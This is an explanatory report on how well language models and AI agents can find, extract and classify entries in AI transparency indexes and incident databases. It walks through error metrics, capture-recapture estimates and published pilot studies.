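# How far language models can be trusted to check the datasets used for AI oversight

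## What data does AI oversight rest on, and what does it mean to check it?

AI oversight means finding out what AI companies and their systems do, and holding the companies accountable for it. Regulators, researchers, journalists and auditors mostly do this from outside the companies. Much of what they know comes from data that has already been compiled into tables, where each row records a claim about a company, an event or a product and is backed by a document. Transparency indexes score AI companies' public disclosures against a list of indicators. Incident databases collect reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI systems. Audit evidence files contain the documents and test results on which auditors based their verdicts. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of the compiling and checking. Judging how well they do it requires knowing what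 an entry looks like and what makes it correct.

### What an entry looks like

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI companies since 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which many other products run. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Each indicator has a name, a short question, notes on what would earn the point, and an example of a good answer.

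Indicator 25 in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows how much a score can depend on the notes. (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models.) The question is whether the company discloses its compute provider, meaning whose data centres it uses to build the model. The evidence is two public announcements, one that Anthropic has chosen Google Cloud as its cloud provider and one that it has named Amazon's cloud arm its primary training partner. Someone who had read only the question would probably have given the point. The scorers gave 0 because neither announcement establishes who provided the computing for Claude Opus 4, the model under review. Under the notes, a company with several providers gets the point only if it makes a reasonable effort to describe the split, and Anthropic treats the split as confidential.

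The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue that editors build mostly from news reports and other open sources. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the database's working definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." with an AI system involved. In *Incident 1476* (AI Incident Database, 2026), for example, officers in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee Williams on 23 June 2021 on warrants from Maryland, a state Williams had never visited, after face recognition software wrongly matched Williams to a suspect in bank fraud cases. Williams spent about six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. The entry has a description and fields for the date, the alleged developer and deployer of the system, the people harmed, the systems involved and the type of risk. Its only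 source is an article by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights organisation.

Examples of audit files are harder to give because auditors rarely publish them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes the "criterion audit", in which an outside auditor tests a system against set criteria, and applies it to New York City's Local Law 144. That law, in effect since 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. A city rule lets the auditor use test data, such as synthetic job applicants, only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. A line in the audit file might hold that rule, the number of past applicants on record, and whether the auditor found that number large enough.

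*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave much of the judgment about what is large enough to the auditor, along with which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Standards are even less settled for the most advanced AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for predefined criteria for sufficient evidence, and finds that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists. Someone who checks such a file can confirm that a document contains what the auditor recorded, but has no fixed standard for judging whether it was enough.

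Policymakers and journalists use these entries. According to Wan and colleagues, the index's first edition contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs a second incident database to supply evidence for AI policy, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Journalists report counts of entries. For example, TechRound (2026) reported that the AI Incident Database had logged 346 cases in 2025, 179 of them deepfakes.

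A wrong 0 in the index pushes a company down a public ranking and may persuade a legislator to mandate a disclosure that already exists, while a wrong 1 hides a missing disclosure. A wrong name in an incident entry is a false accusation against an organisation. A wrong line in an audit file can leave a biased hiring tool in use. Correct entries can also mislead when they are counted together. Atherton (2026), an editor of the incident database, warns readers of *AI Incident Roundup* not to treat clusters of new entries as a measure of how often harms occur. A large group of entries from Kosovo appeared partly because Atherton had decided to work backwards through local news there.

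### Four different jobs

"Checking the data" covers at least four jobs, and a checker can be good at one and poor at another.

Finding means locating the documents relevant to an entry. Later steps can't use a document missed at this one. For companies that submitted no report, Wan and colleagues searched company websites, code repositories, model cards (developers' descriptions of their models), papers and regulatory filings.

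Extraction means copying a fact from a document into a field. Even a date can have more than one correct value. The AI Incident Database enters the Williams case under June 2021, when the arrest happened. The OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026) carries the date 14 April 2026, the day the ACLU filed its complaints. Both dates are correct, but anyone who counts incidents by year will get different totals from the two databases. Sometimes there is no right date to copy. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can tell exactly when the algorithm came into use or when the harm to the families ended.

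Classification means placing an item in a category under some scheme, and here the category depends heavily on the scheme. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541* (2026) concerns a Waymo robotaxi that drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix. The passenger got out as a train approached, and no one reported an injury. The database counts this as an incident because its definition includes near harm. The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it, so the same drive appears to be a hazard under its definitions.

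The Williams case is harder to classify. The model-generated text in the OECD's entry attributes the harm to a malfunction of the AI system. In the AI Incident Database, where a machine also assigned the risk category, the case is filed under "lack of capability or robustness". The ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* calls the search result faulty, but it also argues that the software did what its makers designed it to do, which is to find people who look alike, and it faults the detectives for apparently looking no further. The scheme that the machine's label comes from also has a domain for human-computer interaction, and a careful person could file the case there without getting any facts wrong.

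Verification starts from a recorded fact and tests whether the source supports it, the reverse of extraction. The arrest date and time in jail in the Williams entry match the ACLU's page on the case. The deployer field is harder to verify. The editors list three Maryland county police departments as deployers of the system. According to the ACLU, a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to Crimedex, an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran the face search, and the bank passed the result on to detectives in the three counties. Whether the police "deployed" the system depends on whether acting on another person's search counts as deployment. The entry also lists Crimedex among the AI systems involved, which looks like a loose use of the field if Crimedex is a mailing list.

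Verification tests only what somebody has recorded, so it misses omissions, which are facts that the source contains but the checker failed to record. Someone has to search the source again to find them.

### Why "they don't disclose it" is the harder claim

One good passage is enough to support a claim that the documents contain something. To meet Indicator 3 in the Anthropic report, the company must disclose the name of its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and how site owners can opt out. The scorers gave the point because the crawler's name, ClaudeBot, and the opt-out rules are in public documents that anyone can check.

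No single passage can prove that a company has disclosed nothing on a subject. The claim is only as reliable as the search behind it, which depends on the sites and languages covered and the cutoff date. Some documents from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had no English version, so the index team needed a Chinese speaker to read them. Without one, a checker could have recorded information as undisclosed because it couldn't read the documents.

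Nondisclosure is sometimes easy to check because the company admits it. For indicator 16, the size of the training data, Anthropic answers that the information is proprietary and not public, and a checker can quote that answer. Nondisclosure is much harder to check when the company says nothing.

The index's scoring procedure gives some idea of how much a first pass leaves open, even when the scorers are specialists with months to do the work. Wan and colleagues sent every company its initial scores and invited a response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on 18.9 of the 100 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. Not all of these changes reflect documents the scorers missed, because companies could also explain unclear passages, and seven of the 13 were amending reports they had written themselves.

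What a company leaves undisclosed can also change over time. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its training in 2024 but not in 2025. A checker who found the old figures could easily record a disclosure that the company no longer makes.

An empty field in an incident database can mean that the source does not give the answer, that nobody knows it, or that the editor overlooked it, and a checker cannot tell which from the blank alone. Paeth and colleagues describe a partial remedy, a classification scheme in which annotators store the snippet of text they relied on, give their reasons, and mark each label as "known" or "potential". The next checker can then review the evidence and reasoning behind each label.

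### Measuring a checker

Suppose a company has disclosed 40 of 100 indicators. A model reads the company's documents and reports 36 as disclosed, 34 of them correctly. The remaining entries in the table are then 2 indicators wrongly reported as disclosed, 6 disclosed indicators that the model missed, and 58 correctly reported as undisclosed.

| | Truly disclosed | Truly not disclosed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
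| Model reports "disclosed" | 34 | 2 | 36 |
| Model reports "not disclosed" | 6 | 58 | 64 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of items present that the checker finds (34 ÷ 40 = 85%). The six it missed are omissions. Specificity is the share of absent items that the checker correctly leaves out (58 ÷ 60 = 97%). Precision is the share of reported items that are correct (34 ÷ 36 = 94%).

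Kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Treat the model as one rater and the truth as the other. They agree on 34 + 58 = 92 items out of 100, or 0.92. Now imagine that the model had scattered its 36 "disclosed" marks at random. It would match the truth on a disclosed item with probability 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.144, and on an undisclosed one with probability 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.384, which makes 0.528 in all. Kappa is the part of the remaining room for agreement that the model actually fills:

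(0.92 − 0.528) ÷ (1 − 0.528) = 0.392 ÷ 0.472 ≈ 0.83

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because raw agreement overstates how well careless checkers perform. A checker that marked all 100 indicators "not disclosed" without opening a document would agree with the truth 60% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

In the table, two of the model's 36 claims of presence are wrong (about 6%), as are six of its 64 claims of absence (about 9%). If sensitivity fell to 70% with the same two false finds, 12 of the 70 claims of absence would be wrong (17%). Precision would barely change (28 ÷ 30 = 93%), so someone who looked only at precision would hardly notice the drop in sensitivity.

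Precision also depends on how common real cases are. The OECD reports that its monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and identifies around ten incidents or hazards (elsewhere in the same document the figure is 30). If ten of those 1,000 events were real cases, the imaginary model from the table would catch eight or nine of them and wrongly flag about 33 of the other 990. Roughly four out of five of its flags would be false, even though its sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

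All of these calculations depend on knowing the correct answers. In practice, people's answers serve as the reference standard, and people differ. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but didn't eliminate it.

### Why maintainers turn to models

The OECD's AI incident monitor uses language models to sort news articles, mostly because there are too many to read. Event Registry, the news service that supplies the monitor, processes more than 150,000 articles a day. By late October 2026, the monitor listed about 18,579 incidents and hazards. Editors still curate the AI Incident Database, which added 148 new incident numbers between May and July 2026, bringing the numbering to 1618. In 2024 it held a little over 750 incidents.

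Expert time is the other constraint. For the 2025 index, two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs, making 2,600 judgements before anyone discussed disagreements. The edition took a year. The team spent weeks gathering documents for the six companies that had not submitted a report, using an AI agent alongside its own search.

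## Can a language model find what AI companies disclose?

Wan and colleagues tested how well an AI agent could find company disclosures. The agent, a language model that can run web searches and open documents by itself, also helped gather documents for the 2025 transparency index. In mid-2025, they had it search for disclosures from the six companies that had not submitted a report: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. People on the team searched for the same companies' disclosures in parallel, and the team then compared the two sets of results.

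### The test

The agent ran on Claude 4, so an Anthropic model was searching for Anthropic's disclosures as well as other companies'. For each company, the team specified which sites the agent could search, such as the company's own website and its pages on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models. The people worked under the same restriction because the index counts only official company communications.

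The agent assessed the 100 indicators one at a time. For each, it received the definition, the scoring notes and the example of a good disclosure. It could then make up to 10 web searches, refining them as results came in, and extract text from any PDFs it found, where companies often put technical details. It returned a score of 0 or 1, a confidence level, the evidence with links, a list of what was missing and a justification.

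The team used the agent's evidence but not its scores. For each indicator, team members compared that evidence with their own and marked whether the two searches had found roughly the same information, the people had found more, or the agent had found more. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the number of indicators on which the people had found more (the agent's misses), and the second is the number on which the agent had found more (the people's misses).

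| Company | Upstream (34 indicators) | Model (30) | Downstream (36) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 8 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 5 / 14 | 16 / 16 |
| Anthropic | 2 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 2 / 10 | 9 / 13 |
| DeepSeek | 4 / 1 | 3 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 9 / 11 |
| Midjourney | 1 / 0 | 0 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 8 |
| Mistral | 0 / 0 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 12 | 6 / 17 |
| xAI | 2 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 8 | 4 / 13 |
| Mean | 2.8 / 0.5 | 2.5 / 3.8 | 2.7 / 8.7 | 8 / 13 |

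On average, the agent missed information on 8 indicators per company and found more than the people did on 13. It did better than the people for five of the six companies and equally well for Alibaba. Anthropic has released much more capable models since then, so a current agent would probably do better, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

Much of the extra information the agent found probably didn't earn a point, because it was partial or backed up something the team already had. xAI's final score was 14, and the agent had found extra information on 13 of its indicators. If each find had earned a point, the team would have found almost nothing by itself. Wan and colleagues don't report how many scores the extra information changed.

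### Why the agent did better downstream

Upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Downstream indicators cover what happens once people use it, including usage statistics, acceptable use policies, rewards for reporting bugs, and whistleblower protection. The remaining 30 indicators concern the model itself and its release.

Across the six companies, the agent missed information on 17 upstream indicators and added to what the people found on only 3. On downstream indicators, it missed information on 16 and added to what they found on 52. Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream facts tend to be in a few documents, such as model cards, that a searcher has to read closely and understand. Downstream facts are scattered over many pages, and most are easy to recognise once a search finds the right page.

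The agent's design probably had the same effect. It could run up to ten searches for each of 100 indicators, or 1,000 per company, far more than most people would have the patience for. That helps it find facts scattered across policy and help pages. But the agent handled each indicator separately, so it never read one technical report through with all 34 upstream indicators in mind, as a person might.

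The agent missed about the same number of things per company in all three domains (2.8, 2.5 and 2.7), while the people's misses ranged from 0.5 upstream to 8.7 downstream. The agent still looks weak upstream because there was so little to find there that missing even two facts was a lot. Midjourney and Mistral ended up with no upstream points, and Anthropic and xAI with three at most.

Twelve of the 17 upstream misses involved Alibaba and DeepSeek. Both companies earned more upstream points than the other four, so there was more to miss. Some of their documents were also available only in Chinese. Six companies are too few to separate the effect of language from that of long documents.

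### Different kinds of mistakes

The people's main mistake was leaving out relevant information. The agent did this too, but it also produced false positives, passages that looked relevant but didn't answer the question. False positives are an easy mistake to make. For example, the announcements about Anthropic's cloud partners seem to name a compute provider but don't satisfy the indicator. The agent also wrote much more than the people did, which left more room for irrelevant material. Deciding whether a passage counted often took expertise, and the team manually reviewed everything the agent retrieved.

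Wan and colleagues don't report how many false positives the agent produced, so its precision is unknown, and so is much of the work involved in using it. The human search took weeks, and the agent could clearly save some of that time. But the published figures leave open the possibility that it returned three irrelevant passages for every useful one, in which case an expert would have to read four passages to find one useful one.

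The people who judged which search had found more were from the team that did the human search. That team had also built the agent, so it's hard to say which search any bias would have favored.

### How good is a first pass by people?

If Wan and colleagues had used the people's findings as the reference standard, the 78 cases in which the agent found more than the people did would have counted against the agent.

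People who compile datasets usually defend their quality by showing that the scorers agree with each other, and the index does well by that measure. The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and disagreed on 138. Agreement was about 85% in both earlier editions. The paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Scores averaged about 31 before the companies replied. If each scorer awarded a point 31% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.31² + 0.69² ≈ 0.57, and kappa would be (0.894 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.75.

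That is respectable agreement on scoring, but it doesn't measure how well the search worked, because both scorers used the same collected information. If the search had missed a page, both would have given a 0 and agreed.

The companies' replies are a better check on the search, because a company is likely to know where its own documents are. After these replies, the average score rose by almost 10 points to 40.69, so nearly a quarter of the final points were missing from the first pass. The median rise was 9. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points, even though it had written its own report. Even insiders with at least four weeks to describe their own company can omit or fail to explain a good deal on the first try.

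Some of that rise came from clarifications, and the team also changed a few scores to apply its criteria consistently. Wan and colleagues don't break the rise down by cause, so poor searching might explain only a small part of it. Still, if an answer key changes this much when someone checks it, a model's disagreement with the first version is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

### Estimating what both searches missed

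Nobody has a complete list of what any of these companies has disclosed, so nobody can calculate the sensitivity of either search. The test can show that one search missed a disclosure only if the other search found it.

Two separate searches do make an estimate possible, using capture-recapture, a method named for its use in counting animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back, and later checks what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists widely use the method to estimate how complete disease registers are, according to *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*. That study used it while matching the papers cited in medical reviews to their records in the PubMed database.

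Here is how it would work for disclosures, with invented numbers. Suppose that people find 40 of a company's disclosures, the agent finds 45, and 32 appear on both lists. The agent has found 32 of the people's 40, or 80%. If the agent is equally likely to find any disclosure, whether or not the people found it, then its 45 finds should also be about 80% of everything there is. The total is therefore about 45 ÷ 0.8, or 56. The general formula multiplies the two lists and divides by the overlap:

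40 × 45 ÷ 32 ≈ 56

Together the two searches found 40 + 45 − 32 = 53 different disclosures out of an estimated 56, so both missed about 3. The estimated sensitivity is about 71% for the people (40 ÷ 56) and 80% for the agent (45 ÷ 56).

In this example, 8 disclosures are only on the people's list and 13 are only on the agent's. These numbers match the average gaps in the real test, but the overlap of 32 is made up, and the estimates depend heavily on it. If the gaps stayed the same but the lists shared only 10 disclosures, the people would have found 18 and the agent 23. The estimated total would be 18 × 23 ÷ 10 ≈ 41, so about 10 disclosures would be on neither list, and the people's sensitivity would fall to about 43%.

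The published results don't show which disclosures both searches found. Indicators marked "same or similar" would include those where both searches found nothing, and where one search found more, the other may also have found something. To use the method, the team would have to publish both lists of individual disclosures.

The formula also assumes that the two searches are independent, and they rarely are. Some disclosures are easy for anyone to find, like a usage policy linked from the company's home page, and others are hard for everyone. Suppose that the company in the first example has 35 easy disclosures and 50 hard ones. The agent finds all 35 easy ones and the people find 30 of them. Each side also finds 10 of the hard ones, with 2 in common. The lists still come to 40 and 45, with an overlap of 32, so the formula gives 56 again, but the true total is 85. Neither search found 32 of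 the disclosures, while the formula implies that only 3 were missed. The easy disclosures inflate the overlap, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are.

Applying the formula to each group separately solves the problem in this example (30 × 35 ÷ 30 = 35, and 10 × 10 ÷ 2 = 50). In practice nobody knows in advance which disclosures are obscure, but splitting the indicators by domain would help a little.

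Other errors push the estimate up. If people are good at finding upstream facts and the agent is good at finding downstream ones, their lists will overlap less than chance would predict, and the estimated total will be too high. False positives have the same effect. If 5 of the agent's 45 finds were irrelevant and appeared only on its list, removing them would lower the estimate from 56 to 50.

No capture-recapture formula can account for disclosures that neither search could have reached. The people and the agent searched only the same official sites, so both lists and the estimate would leave out any document posted elsewhere. These limits make capture-recapture more useful for warning that disclosures are missing than for measuring how many. A small overlap between the lists is good evidence that many are still missing, but a large overlap is weaker evidence that the search is complete.

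### What later indexes have done

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 AI agents, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, with 45 fields of information on each. The team used language models at two points. They first asked research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google which agents were the most significant, which produced 95 candidates. People made the final selection. The team also compared the candidates with three existing lists and consulted two experts on the Chinese market, an informal way of looking for agents the first search had missed.

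The second use came after people had filled in all 1,350 fields and a second annotator had reviewed each one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then searched the web for primary sources on every field and returned its own answer, with links, a confidence rating and any discrepancies. An annotator compared the two answers and checked all of the model's sources. This process should catch some errors that people have stopped noticing, but Staufer and colleagues don't report how many answers changed as a result or how often the model was wrong.

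Their design also makes it impossible to estimate what both the humans and the model missed, because the model's prompt included the human answer. Including it is sensible for verifying a recorded fact but works less well for finding omissions, since a model given "None found" as the current answer may be more inclined to repeat it. This matters because the index's main findings include the absence of public information in 135 of 240 safety fields. Company replies were also less of a safeguard than in the Stanford index. Only 23% of the companies responded at all, and the team received substantive comments on just 4 of the 30 agents.

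The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Its methodology describes desk research, a company survey and grading by seven experts, and doesn't mention language models. One link in the report, to an OECD publication, ends in a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. Somebody evidently used the chatbot to find at least one background source, but the tag doesn't show how the institute collected its evidence on the companies. Readers of a published index can't tell whether its compilers used a model in the search unless the compilers say so.

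*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a pipeline in which several agents extract public documentation and score it by consensus. Evaluating 50 models cost less than $3, or about six cents each, so an index could afford to repeat its search every week. But the pipeline scores xAI at about 80%, while xAI tied for last place in the Stanford index with 14 points out of 100. The two use different criteria, so much of the gap may come from the criteria rather than the search. To find out, people would have to search for the same 50 models' documentation and apply the same criteria, which would cost much more than running the pipeline.

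## Can a language model classify AI incidents as reliably as an expert?

Classifying AI incidents means deciding whether a news story about an AI system describes an incident, what kind of incident it was, and how serious the harm was. Two of the main sources of public statistics on AI incidents leave most of these decisions to language models. The OECD's monitor uses them to pick incidents and hazards out of the daily news. The AI Incident Tracker, run by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, uses language models to sort incidents that the editors of the AI Incident Database have already accepted.

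People use these labels to identify trends. For example, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and describes which themes make up a growing or shrinking share of the coverage.

### How the OECD monitor picks out incidents

The monitor starts from "events", which are clusters of news articles that Event Registry has grouped together because they cover the same happening. It takes only events tagged with an AI-related concept, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. Since November 2024, the OECD has put these events through five steps every day:

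1. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and throws out those that seem to have nothing to do with AI incidents or hazards.
2. A larger model, GPT-4o, reads the remaining summaries and labels each event an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, but from their full text, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. An "incident" becomes a "hazard" if two of its three articles come out as hazards. If no article comes out as either, the monitor drops the event.
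4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary, and details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country. It works from three articles from different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it becomes a new entry.

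Mistakes in step 1 are permanent because no later step includes the discarded events. The vote in step 3 can correct a misleading summary, but it helps less if the articles aren't independent. Newspapers often reprint the same agency story, so all three articles may contain the same misleading sentence. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

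### Half of the flags can be false

Real cases are so rare among the monitor's 1,000 or so daily events that even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of those events are real, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%:

- real events flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alarms: 990 × 0.01 = 9.9
- precision: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 9.9) ≈ 49%

The classifier labels 99% of all events correctly, but about half of its flags are false. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision only to 50%, while a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to about 91%.

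This is a good reason to have a second model check the first one's flags. If the second model were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would let through 0.1 of the 9.9 false alarms and keep about 9 of the real events, so nearly every remaining flag would be correct. But GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o come from the same company and read the same summaries, so they are likely to misclassify the same stories. If GPT-4o let through half the false alarms, about 5 would remain alongside the 9 real events, and more than a third of the remaining flags would be false.

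These accuracy figures are hypothetical, because the OECD doesn't publish real ones. Its methodology page gives no error rate for any of the five steps, only a general warning that entries may contain errors and omissions. The precision in the example also depends on which of the OECD's two figures for daily detections is right. If 30 rather than 10 of the 1,000 events were real, the precision would be about 75%.

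The monitor's totals fit the higher figure better. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 14,530 incidents and hazards in spring 2026, and by late October the monitor listed about 18,579. The increase is roughly 22 entries a day, although some may be older events that the OECD has reprocessed.

Researchers who use the monitor have found entries that don't belong there. According to Mengesha and colleagues, its filters let in stories that combine several cases, articles explaining a general pattern, and accounts of possible vulnerabilities. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened every record again for actual harm and merged duplicates before using the data. They were left with 6,129 incidents from the monitor, which had listed 9,218 a few months earlier. As well as false positives,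 the difference includes duplicates and incidents that they credited to other databases, so it isn't a false positive rate.

### When two reports describe one incident

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Coverage of a lawsuit or an investigation often appears months or years after the harm, so one incident can become several entries unless o3-mini detects the connection.

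In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested how well software can match reports to known incidents, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Two of the reports describe the same warehouse accident, but one headline reports 54 Amazon workers treated after a discharge of bear repellent, while the other reports 24 workers sent to hospital.

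The best system was a small model that turns texts into lists of numbers, so that a computer can measure how similar the texts are. It put the right incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2% of the test reports. With titles alone, the figure was 77.2%. When the team added training reports in date order, as they would arrive in practice, the figure ranged from 88.3% to 95.3%.

These are good results for a tool that gives an editor a shortlist. But every test report belonged to an incident already on the list, so the test didn't show whether the system can recognise a new incident. A monitor that counts incidents has to decide whether each event is already on the list.

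Sometimes there is no correct answer for a model to find. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) raises the question of whether repeats of the same failure should count as one incident or many. Paeth and colleagues describe investigations that group car accidents together without the details needed to tell them apart, so even a better model couldn't separate those accidents using the investigations alone.

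### How the MIT tracker sorts incidents

The tracker avoids the rare-event problem because the database's editors have already decided what counts as an incident. Its job is to classify them, and it now covers 1,600, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. It uses five schemes:

| Scheme | What the model decides | Ratings per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How serious the harm was, for each of 10 types | 10 |
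| EU AI Act risk level | Minimal, limited, high or unacceptable | 1 |
| Causal | Who or what caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and when it arose | 3 |
| Domain | One of 7 broad kinds of risk | 1 |
| Subdomain | One of 24 narrower kinds | 1 |

The "lack of capability or robustness" label on the Williams case is one of these subdomains.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original tool, which called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and assigned the risk categories. In the second, it rated severity from the list of harms alone, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to wrong ratings. The tool also stored a short justification for each decision so people could trace mistakes.

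Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. A few ratings were much further off, sometimes because the reports had little detail or were inconsistent. Mylius gives no sample size, so the 20% is a rough estimate. The spot-checks also don't show how much of the disagreement was due to model error, since two people might disagree just as often.

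### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study that measured how often two people differ. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents under all five schemes, using the same instructions as the models. The sample had one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for every rating.

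The team compared eight models' classifications with this consensus. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2, the open model Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

For schemes without a natural order, such as the domains, the team counted exact matches. For severity and the EU risk levels, it also used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. A rating one level off costs 1, two levels off costs 4, and three levels off costs 9. The formula compares the average penalty with what chance would produce:

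weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

The scale is the same as for ordinary kappa, and a score below zero is worse than chance.

Suppose the consensus rates one of ten incidents as minimal risk, three as limited, five as high and one as unacceptable. A model rates one limited incident as high and one high incident as limited, and gets the rest right. Its average penalty is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2, chance would give 1.28, and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.84, an excellent score. If the model also rates the unacceptable incident as minimal, that one extra error raises the average penalty to 1.1. Chance would now give 1.34, so weighted kappa falls to about 0.18, a poor score.

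The two reviewers' agreement was 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on EU risk level. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.31 is only "fair," so a model doesn't have to be very good to match it.

All eight models beat the human figure on the causal scheme, and several beat it on severity. Most were close to it on domains, and the models that fell short on subdomains did so by about one incident. The EU risk levels were much harder for the models, and four of them (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) scored below zero. Across all the models and prompts the team tried, 43% of the wrong answers were too high and 57% were too low.

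The team then asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where the models disagreed with the consensus, and to suggest five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human figure on every scheme.

The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Rerunning the tracker with a model as inconsistent as Haiku would change many labels. But a model can be consistent and still inaccurate if it makes the same mistake every time. Despite its inconsistency, Haiku was one of the three models that most clearly beat the human severity figure.

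### Does the pilot support its conclusion?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that the models' accuracy is comparable to the human baseline. The tracker's page of MIT AI Risk Initiative classifications now includes much the same claim. The pilot is weak evidence of this for three reasons.

The sample was only ten incidents, which the team acknowledges is very small. On three of the schemes, each incident is worth ten percentage points of accuracy. A model that gets 8 out of 10 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Severity has 100 ratings, but they come from the same ten incidents, so a single confusing article can affect ten of them.

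The team also revised the prompt using the same ten incidents on which it then scored the result, so the score may overstate how well the prompt would work on other incidents. The clarifications may well be good, but only a test on new incidents can show that. Picking the best of several prompts also raises scores. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could replace human annotators on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the combinations tested with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each could use the best of five prompting techniques. That gain is probably a mix of real improvement and luck. The MIT team plans a larger study with a separate set of incidents for checking the prompt.

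The last problem would remain even with thousands of incidents. The human baseline is the agreement between two people working alone, while the models' scores are their agreement with a consensus. A consensus usually contains fewer mistakes than one person's answers, which makes it easier to agree with.

Suppose that two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. They agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so the human baseline is 68%. If discussion always settles their disagreements correctly, the consensus is right 96% of the time. A model that is right only 75% of the time will match that consensus on 73% of incidents:

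0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.73

The model beats the human baseline even though it is worse than either reviewer. It would score 65% against each reviewer's own answers, which correctly places it below the baseline. Real discussions don't always reach the right answer, so the effect in the pilot may be smaller. The team already has both reviewers' original ratings, so it could make the fairer comparison without collecting new data.

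Statisticians have developed tests of whether a model can label data as reliably as a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators as well as that person does. Omar and colleagues instead replace one human answer per item with the model's and check whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. Their test needs at least three human answers per item, and about 100 items are often enough.

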